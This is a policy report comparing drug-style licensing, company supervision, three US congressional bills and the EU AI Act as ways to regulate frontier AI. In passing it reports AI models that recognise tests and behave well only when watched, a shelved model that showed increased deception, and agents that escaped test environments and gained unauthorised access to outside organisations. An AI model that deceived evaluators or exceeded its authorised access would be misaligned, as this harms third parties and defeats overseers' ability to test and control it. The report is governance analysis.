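Drug licensing requires the company that makes a product to show that it is safe, whereas a government that wanted to restrict CFCs had to assemble the case against them. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress to regulate AI through a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, also called for FDA-style approval in October 2026.

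*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions a drug-style licensing regime needs to work. It concludes that frontier AI may not meet them yet but could in the future.

### How a drug wins approval

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which describes the animal results, the manufacturing method and the plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. In Phase I, between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients who have the disease, so a mistake in either of these early phases harms few people. Phase III typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several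 thousand patients.

The company then submits a large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data. A standard review takes about ten months, and the drug stays off the market unless the FDA approves it. After approval, the agency can order more studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug.

Many other regimes require tests or disclosure, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works differently because the regulator can also block the product. A regulator usually demands more certainty than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Suppose a product will earn its maker $100 million if it is safe, and cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost reputation if it is harmful. The maker can expect to profit from launching if it thinks the chance of safety is above one third. If a harmful product would do $900 million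 of damage to the public, a regulator weighing that against the same $100 million benefit should want a chance above 90%. A maker that is only 60% sure the product is safe has to run more experiments or give up. Those experiments account for most of the cost of approval, and the agency's decision accounts for very little.

The veto also affects how companies behave over time. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company will soon need the regulator's approval again, and a good reputation can shorten the wait.

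A regulator has much less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 for review. An AI regulator that let developers release a model before studying its dangers should expect similar results.

### The deaths behind the FDA's powers

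Before the FDA had a veto over new drugs, federal officials acting under a 1906 law could inspect medicines and remove them only after they had gone on sale. Vaccines were an exception, because Congress had introduced a form of pre-sale control for them in 1902. In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

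Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. By default, a company could still start selling if the FDA did not object within a set period.

Congress tightened drug licensing after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in roughly 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the American applicant for more data, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. The company still gave samples to doctors, and some American babies were affected. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug works and barred them from selling it until the FDA explicitly approved it.

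Both reforms followed injuries, but the injuries alone did not make approval workable. Carpenter and Ezell also credit advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trial design, without which reviewers would have had little to base a decision on. They note that waiting for AI regulation to develop the same way is a problem because the most severe outcomes could be hard to recover from. Thalidomide gives some reason for hope, since Congress acted on a disaster that had happened mostly in other countries.

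### Where frontier models differ from drugs

Approval needs an identifiable product. In medicine this is the molecule, and the law defines when one counts as new. Every tablet contains the same substance, so a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A frontier model is harder to define. Developers and customers can fine-tune it (train it further on new material) or place it in scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Either step can alter how dangerous the model is, and nobody has settled how big a change makes a new product. Treating every change as a new product would overwhelm reviewers with applications, but if no change counted, one approval would cover systems that nobody had tested. Carpenter and Ezell mention methods that make models harder to modify for harmful purposes, but treat their usefulness as an open question.

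Regulators also have to be able to identify the companies. Drug makers are easy to find because trials are expensive, patents require a named applicant, and every dossier has a sponsor who answers for it. The developers of frontier models are also well known for now. But far more companies build products on these models, often without the expertise or access to test them well, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it. High training costs could keep the industry concentrated, but better algorithms could let in many smaller developers. Regulation itself might make companies easier to observe, since a company that must file regular reports sets up a compliance department.

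Toxicologists know most of what can go wrong with a drug. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so trials routinely measure liver damage, and statisticians have standard models of how often it occurs. AI evaluators have no comparable list of dangers. Much of their work is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and it tends to find dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with supervisors' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The problem goes beyond unknown probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), because some of the possible outcomes may also be unknown.

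Better science could narrow this gap. Researchers who study how models work internally may find dangerous tendencies that are not visible in the models' behaviour, and incident reports could show which failures recur. But progress in turning this work into a standard has been slow. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) says there is still no settled science for assessing frontier models.

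A regulator also has to know that development and testing are taking place. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs hospitals, patients, outside statisticians and a molecule registered with the FDA. Insurers and pharmacies would soon notice an unapproved medicine on general sale. Even so, companies leave many trials unreported. An AI developer can train, test and use a model without involving any outsider. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could then go wrong. It might see only some of a developer's tests, approve a model and never see the modified version, or see every test and still miss a tendency that none of them revealed.

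They suggest that data-centre operators could report very large training runs, which use conspicuous amounts of computing power and electricity. This would have been a better signal in 2024 than it is now, because most of the Claude models of 2026 required little computation. The Council on Foreign Relations says that outside evaluators still get access for testing at each company's discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

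The remaining condition is enforcement. The FDA can take illegal medicines off the market, and a badly tested drug sold only abroad mostly harms people abroad. A dangerous AI model could cause damage anywhere, so a strict country might drive development to a lax one and remain just as exposed. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international minimum rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. They do not assume that standards must sink to the lowest level. European regulators long accepted weaker trials and thinner dossiers than the FDA did, but they later moved towards the American standard. However, drug makers wanted to sell in America, and a developer that uses a model only internally would not have that incentive to meet a foreign standard.

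### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect. If the true rate of that effect were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

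If no cases of a side effect appear in a trial of 3,000 patients, the upper limit on its rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. A fatal reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in such a trial, yet it would kill about 1,000 people if ten million took the drug. This is partly why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

AI models face a harder standard because people use them so often. The table applies the same formula to a model that performs a billion tasks a day, a number chosen for illustration.

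| Independent tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

Most failures would be trivial, but if even one in a million could start a catastrophe, three million clean tests would be far too few.

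Sample size is a smaller obstacle for AI than for medicine, because an AI developer can run three million tests using only computing time, while no drug company could recruit three million volunteers for a trial. But the formula assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use.

Tests of a model are rarely independent. The patients in a drug trial differ in age, genes and habits, but every test of a model uses the same weights, often in similar situations. If the three million tests were small variations on 300 scenarios, and the model always behaved the same way within a scenario, the tests would give only 300 independent results and the bound would be 1 in 100.

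The tests also don't match real use. A model might behave well until it has real passwords and a real opportunity to misuse them, and if no test includes that situation, the regulator can't learn from clean tests how the model would behave in it. Malicious users look for the requests that testers missed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which Pachocki expects to happen more often. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the worry that training could teach models to behave well only when tested.

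When the outcome that matters is too slow or too rare to measure, drug regulators accept surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that stand in for it. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer survival. Unauthorised actions in a test could serve as a surrogate for loss of control. But cancer researchers still argue about how well tumour shrinkage predicts survival, even though they can compare it with later deaths. No such comparison is possible for unauthorised actions, because no loss-of-control catastrophe has happened. Regulators would have good reason to refuse approval to a model with a high rate of such actions, but much less reason to approve one because its rate is low.

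### When the harm reaches people who never used the product

Regulators often approve dangerous drugs. A chemotherapy that kills one patient in 100 may be well worth taking if it saves 20 of them, because the same patients bear the risk and receive the benefit. Each patient can also discuss the choice with a doctor who knows their case.

Weighing benefits against risks patient by patient doesn't work when the harm reaches people other than the patient. The risk of catastrophe from a frontier model also falls on people who never use it. Trial data can't show whether the benefits to users justify that risk, because most of the people who bear it are not in the trial.

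A small first trial limits the harm a drug can do, because the number of people who suffer side effects is roughly proportional to the number who take it. A model that could escape its developer's control might cause a disaster while only a few employees were using it. Releasing such a model to a small group first, like a Phase I trial, would therefore offer much less protection than it does in medicine.

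Some medicines can also harm people who don't take them. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and the weakened virus in oral polio vaccine can occasionally spread and cause paralysis. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge such transmissible risks but point out that infectious disease specialists usually know at least some of the warning signs. Regulators have come to tolerate harm to third parties where they understand how it spreads.

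### Moving approval to an earlier stage

If a frontier model could be dangerous before release, regulators could require approval earlier too. Drug developers already have to file an investigational application before first testing a drug in humans, as well as getting approval before selling it. The equivalent point for a frontier model might be when its developer first uses it for real work inside the company.

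This idea has support outside the academic literature. In a September 2026 open letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They cited incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, and wanted mandatory, independent audits. Carpenter and Ezell mention earlier points at which a government could require approval, including a large training run, some kinds of later modification and the operation of a large data centre.

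Requiring approval earlier in a model's development covers more of the danger but gives reviewers less evidence. Before training starts, there is no model to test, so reviewers can only assess the plan, which mostly means assessing the company: how well it protects the weights, how its staff will monitor the model, and which results would make them stop.

### Licensing the company instead of the model

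Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers directly. They wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, before Dean Ball joined the White House science office. They mainly criticize the use of training computation to decide which models a law covers.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later amendments added a minimum cost of $100 million. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the much smaller o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, but it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also perform better when they have more time to think, which a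 count of training operations doesn't measure.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. They also imagine a regulated model helping its developer find a more efficient design, so that the next model could be more capable and still fall below the threshold. A developer that automates its research could therefore fall outside the regulation just as the danger increased.

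They would instead regulate companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a threshold, perhaps five to ten in the United States. The rules could then cover activities that do not concern any single model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers in this way, partly because financial products change too fast for rules written for each product. The paper deliberately leaves open how strict the rules should be.

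Supervising the company solves the problem of defining the product and makes development easier to observe. It helps less with measuring catastrophic risk, because an inspector inside the company uses the same imperfect tests. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that finds a cheap method. Close supervision also requires a large staff. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and track hundreds of indicators for each large bank every quarter. No AI regulator has comparable capacity.

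In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a related proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Under the plan, as the Council on Foreign Relations describes it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. The White House was reportedly considering a version that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was involved in developing.

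The article lists five unresolved problems. Companies would pay for their own evaluation, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that failed before 2008. Test results could be national secrets, which would make the body a target for spies. Foreign governments might not trust the body, access to models might depend on the companies' goodwill, and the tests are still immature. To address the first problem, the article recommends that the writing of safety standards be funded only from outside the industry, while companies pay for shared testing equipment.

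FINRA supervises brokers continuously, but the body Hassabis proposed would examine models shortly before release. It would therefore have the same main blind spot as drug approval, however it was funded.

### What delay costs

The oldest objection to drug approval is that patients die while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, without making the drugs noticeably better. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, so the law's contribution is uncertain. As DeLong's review described, officials fear another thalidomide, which still gives them a reason to err on the side of delay.

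Delay could do more harm with AI than with drugs, because a slow review would hold up every use of a model at once, including medical research and the repair of insecure software, rather than the treatment of one disease. A ten-month review would also last longer than many models now stay at the frontier. Opponents add that large developers can afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors, and that foreign developers would not have to wait.

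Most of these arguments are persuasive against a regime that copies the FDA's timetable, but less so against a 30-day review, particularly if evaluators start work during development. Customers keep the existing models in the meantime, so the delay sacrifices only the extra value of the new model over that month. A rule that binds all domestic developers also removes one reason for haste, since none of them can gain on the others by testing less.

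Thirty days is enough time to run millions of automated tests, but probably not enough to investigate a strange result or to learn how a model behaves over months of work. Medicine has had similar trouble with its faster routes to approval, which regulators expanded after AIDS patients protested against delays in the 1980s. Under those routes, regulators often rely on surrogate endpoints, and companies promise fuller studies later but are slow to complete them.

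Opponents of licensing have the better argument when a developer can fix the harm after release, because early users find faults that no reviewer would. But relying on early users to find faults is reckless when nobody can reverse the failure.

### What an outside veto would have added at OpenAI

Developers sometimes reject their own models before release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

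An outside veto would probably not have changed this release, since OpenAI's tests found a problem and the company acted on it. The case shows that a developer under heavy competitive pressure can voluntarily hold back a flagship model. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have relaxed the standard if a rival had been about to overtake it. A regulator's veto would matter most for a company that found the same results and wanted to release the model anyway.

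Outside review would also have mattered when OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A drugmaker that changes a formula after a safety failure has to show with new evidence that the change worked. An outside reviewer could have asked whether OpenAI had removed the deceptive tendency or had only trained the model until it passed the tests, since it is hard to tell which happened from a score alone. A reviewer with authority over internal use could also have asked what the shelved model was allowed to do inside the company.

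### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
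|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Government safety standards, with a power to block | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
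| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | Yes | No |

MONITOR, which Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, comes closest to modern drug law because it would keep a model off the market until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the administration refused to create a licensing requirement in its executive order of June 2026. The other two bills are closer to the drug law of 1938, under which a product could be sold unless officials stopped it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or the agency is short of staff, because an overworked regulator delays products that need its approval but lets through those it would have to act to stop.

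FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version scaled its duties to the size of the developer, so it partly regulated companies. It also required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill.

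The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in companies' internal operations. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so it is the closest of the three to an investigational new drug application. The regulator could also require developers to maintain a specified level of human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

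Government testing avoids the conflict of interest of companies paying their evaluators, but agencies would have to compete with developers for staff. Private verification organisations might find staff more easily, but they would need protection from clients who shop around for a lenient examiner.

The larger weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Although that would be quick for a new drug regulator, AI developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

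All three bills may change a great deal before any vote, and there are competing drafts. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, but that their draft would also override state AI laws. A month later, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called that draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

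### The test case under a licence

A licence that applied only to release would let the developer in the test case carry on, because it is not selling the model. The developer could finish the successor, and perhaps the one after that, before it needed anyone's approval.

An investigational stage would require the developer to submit a plan before using the model to work on its successor. The plan would state what the model could access, who would review its changes and which results would end the work. The FDA can stop a drug trial through a clinical hold when participants face an unreasonable risk. An AI regulator with the same power would have a clear reason to use it here, since the tests have already found unauthorised actions.

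Deciding when to lift the hold would be much harder. Suppose the developer retrains the model, which then completes 3,000 varied tasks without an unauthorised action. Even if those tasks were as representative as a random sample of its real work, the result would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of unauthorised actions. A model that performed 10,000 tasks a day could still take about ten such actions daily. The regulator would have to judge whether the developer's monitoring could catch all ten in time, and drug trials offer no method for that.

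A one-month hold would use up part of the developer's lead, and a ten-month hold would probably use up all of it. A domestic rival would face the same review when it reached the same stage, but a foreign one would not. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, the regulator might have only its emergency power, because the rival is months behind and most of the Act would not begin to apply for a year and a half.

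## Frontier models under the EU's product-safety law

Congress has not passed any of its three bills, but the European Union has a binding law on frontier models in force. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) grew out of the EU's rules for toys, lifts and machinery. Unlike drug licensing, those rules let most makers start selling without first getting a regulator's approval.

### How a toy reaches the European market

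EU product law starts with essential requirements, which set out in broad terms what a product must achieve. Toys for children under three, for example, must not have parts that a child could choke on. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, supply the technical detail. Under the toy standard, a toy fails if any loose part fits inside a small cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat. A maker may prove safety in another way, but one that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat the toy as meeting the requirement unless they can show that it doesn't.

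The maker then carries out a conformity assessment. It tests the toy, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. If harmonised standards cover all of the toy's hazards, no outsider needs to be involved. Otherwise, and for riskier products such as pacemakers, an independent body has to check the design. National inspectors then carry out market surveillance, which includes buying products from shops and testing them. They can order a maker to correct a dangerous product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers.

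Self-assessment keeps costs low and lets officials concentrate on suspicious products, but some dangerous toys reach children before an inspector finds them. Legislators tolerate this because a bad toy usually injures few people, and its maker can then fix the design.

### High-risk uses, and a model with no set purpose

The AI Act applies this method to AI systems for "high-risk" uses. Some of these systems are safety components of products such as medical devices. The others are used where errors can seriously harm people, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Makers must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, they assess their own compliance.

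The law's requirements for a system depend on its intended purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can test whether it discriminates against women. A frontier model could rank applicants too, but it could also write malware or plan a laboratory experiment, so its developer has no single purpose to test against. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for such models. Legislators added a separate chapter on them during the negotiations, as generative AI spread.

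The high-risk duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Makers of AI for regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards that makers would need, even though they were writing tests for fairly narrow products such as hiring software. Agreeing on a standard test for loss of control would be much harder, since evaluators still dispute what it should measure.

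### The chapter on general-purpose models

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide the legal definition of systemic risk into three elements:

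- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

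Because foreseeable damage is enough, the Commission can act before there are victims, much as American officials could under the 1977 standard for CFCs.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would just pass the threshold:

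6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047, so fewer frontier models fall below it, but both thresholds become less effective as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and it can also amend the threshold. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

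Hacker and colleagues object to the first element of the definition. On what they consider the most likely reading, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If only the best models can help someone make a dangerous pathogen today, but dozens of cheap ones can in two years, the public would be in more danger, yet the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and decide separately which developers have to meet the duties. Their argument is persuasive for misuse but matters less for loss of control, which will probably appear first in the most capable models.

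Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the models' development, sale or use. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models, and the computers that hold them, against attack.

None of this specifies how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide written by independent experts, is meant to fill that gap. It lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues regret that the list leaves out large-scale discrimination, which already harms people. The drafters argued over this and reached a compromise that mostly favours the extreme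 risks. This is an advantage for governing catastrophic AI risk, because developers use the Code to show they are obeying a binding law, and it now explicitly includes loss of control.

### Part product law, part bank supervision

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than of one part. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the collapse of one local bank set off others. Financial supervisors therefore study the connections between banks as well as each bank's health. The AI Act uses the term for a danger that arises from a single model's capabilities. It does little to address what might happen if thousands of companies' agents, all built on similar models, made the same mistake on the same day.

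In its methods, though, the chapter does borrow from bank supervision:

| Element of the general-purpose rules | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|
| Placing on the market as the trigger | Product safety |
| Benefits for developers that follow an agreed code or standard | Product safety |
| Withdrawal and recall | Product safety |
| Stricter duties for a few of the most important companies | Banking |
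| One EU-level supervisor in place of national inspectors | Banking |
| Continuing private discussion of a company's own risk assessments | Banking |

The supervisor is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. On its AI Act help desk, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first tool, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Bank supervisors work in much the same way. They can learn of a problem long before a market inspector could, but outsiders struggle to judge whether they pressed hard enough. Banks also need a licence and must hold capital to absorb losses, and the AI Act has no equivalent of either requirement.

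### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

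The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Among other things, the AI Office asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and what access they give outside evaluators.

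During tests over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September. These incidents had victims outside the laboratory, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could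 open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the AI Office had used its power to ask questions but had announced no fine or recall under these rules.

The Code has wide support in the industry. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that matters for catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in Euronews (2025) that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer has signed either. Companies that don't sign must still meet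 the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that they do.

### Can product law reach a model that is not for sale?

Product law takes effect when a manufacturer first makes a product available on the market. Legislators extended this rule slightly for models with systemic risk. A developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

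So internal use can trigger the duties, at least on paper. However, putting a system into service for one's own use means using it in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research in the United States. The law also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. A model that writes code for its successor is doing both everyday company work and research, and no court has decided whether the exclusion applies to it.

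The summer escapes raised the same problem. The research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but legislators were thinking of planned trials, and nobody planned for these models to reach the outside world. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who calls the AI Act "product legislation" and says that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

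The Commission argues in its defence that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The law gives this good support. Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and developers have to notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer later builds from the same large pretraining run as one model, so an internal version with more reinforcement learning would fall under the same duties as the version on sale. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May, which makes sense only if some duties already apply during testing. There is also a practical argument for covering development, because a developer that first considered theft or loss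 of control on launch day would be too late.

This defence is convincing for a model that its developer sells, or plans to sell, in Europe, because the later sale gives the Commission a reason to ask how the company built it. The defence is much weaker for a model from a separate training run that the developer never intends to sell, since the developer could say that the model was never a product. Companies will have more reason to keep their best models to themselves as AI becomes more valuable for AI research.

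### Checking and recalling a model

Even for models on the market, the developer does most of the testing. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Toy makers also test their own products, but an inspector can buy the same toy and put its parts in the cylinder. The AI Office can demand access to a model, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it, but it has no harmonised standard to compare a model's test results against.

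Recall works better for some models than for toys, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer within minutes, whereas many owners of a faulty toy never hear about the recall. Repair is harder. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers can say they have fixed a problem, or shut one model down and use another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what must change. They could, for example, have a model's internet access cut off until the developer has solved the safety problem.

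A recall cannot retrieve a stolen model, because the developer no longer controls the copy and the thief has no reason to obey the AI Office. In this case, the only useful part of the law is the duty to protect the model, which only helps if it prevents the theft.

Published weights cause a similar problem, although releasing them is lawful. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some documentation duties, but not from the ones on systemic risk. They must therefore assess the danger before release. If they get it wrong, the Commission can make them take the file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties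 only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes far less.

### The test case under the AI Act

The developer in the test case is not selling its new model, but the AI Office might still have authority over it if the developer does business in Europe. If the developer made the new model by further training a base model that is already on the EU market, the guidelines treat the two as one model. The AI Office could then ask for the test results, conduct its own evaluation of the model and require the developer to restrict what the model can access.

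A model from a new pretraining run would be much harder to regulate. The developer should have notified the Commission about it, so officials might know it existed. But the developer could answer further demands by saying that it was using the model only for research, and outside the EU. Withdrawal and recall would achieve nothing, because no customer has the model. The AI Office could fine the developer, but the developer could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, where such cases often take years, and the successor would be finished by then. The rival would face the same rules if it sold its models in Europe, but otherwise the AI Office could do almost nothing about it.

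## Lawsuits, duties of care and insurance for AI harm

Even where no AI law applies, people harmed by an AI system can sue the company that made it. The EU's market inspectors have to look for dangerous products, but in a lawsuit the injured person brings the problem to court. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt. That incentive is reasonably strong for harms a company can afford to pay for, but very weak for a catastrophe.

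### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant nearly always has to show an injury and show that the defendant caused it. What else the claimant must prove depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | What else the claimant must show | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and took less care than was reasonable | A driver who was looking at a phone |
| Product defect | The product's design, manufacture or warnings made it unreasonably dangerous | A heater with no cut-off switch |
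| Strict liability | Only that the defendant carried on an abnormally dangerous activity | A firm that blasts rock near houses |

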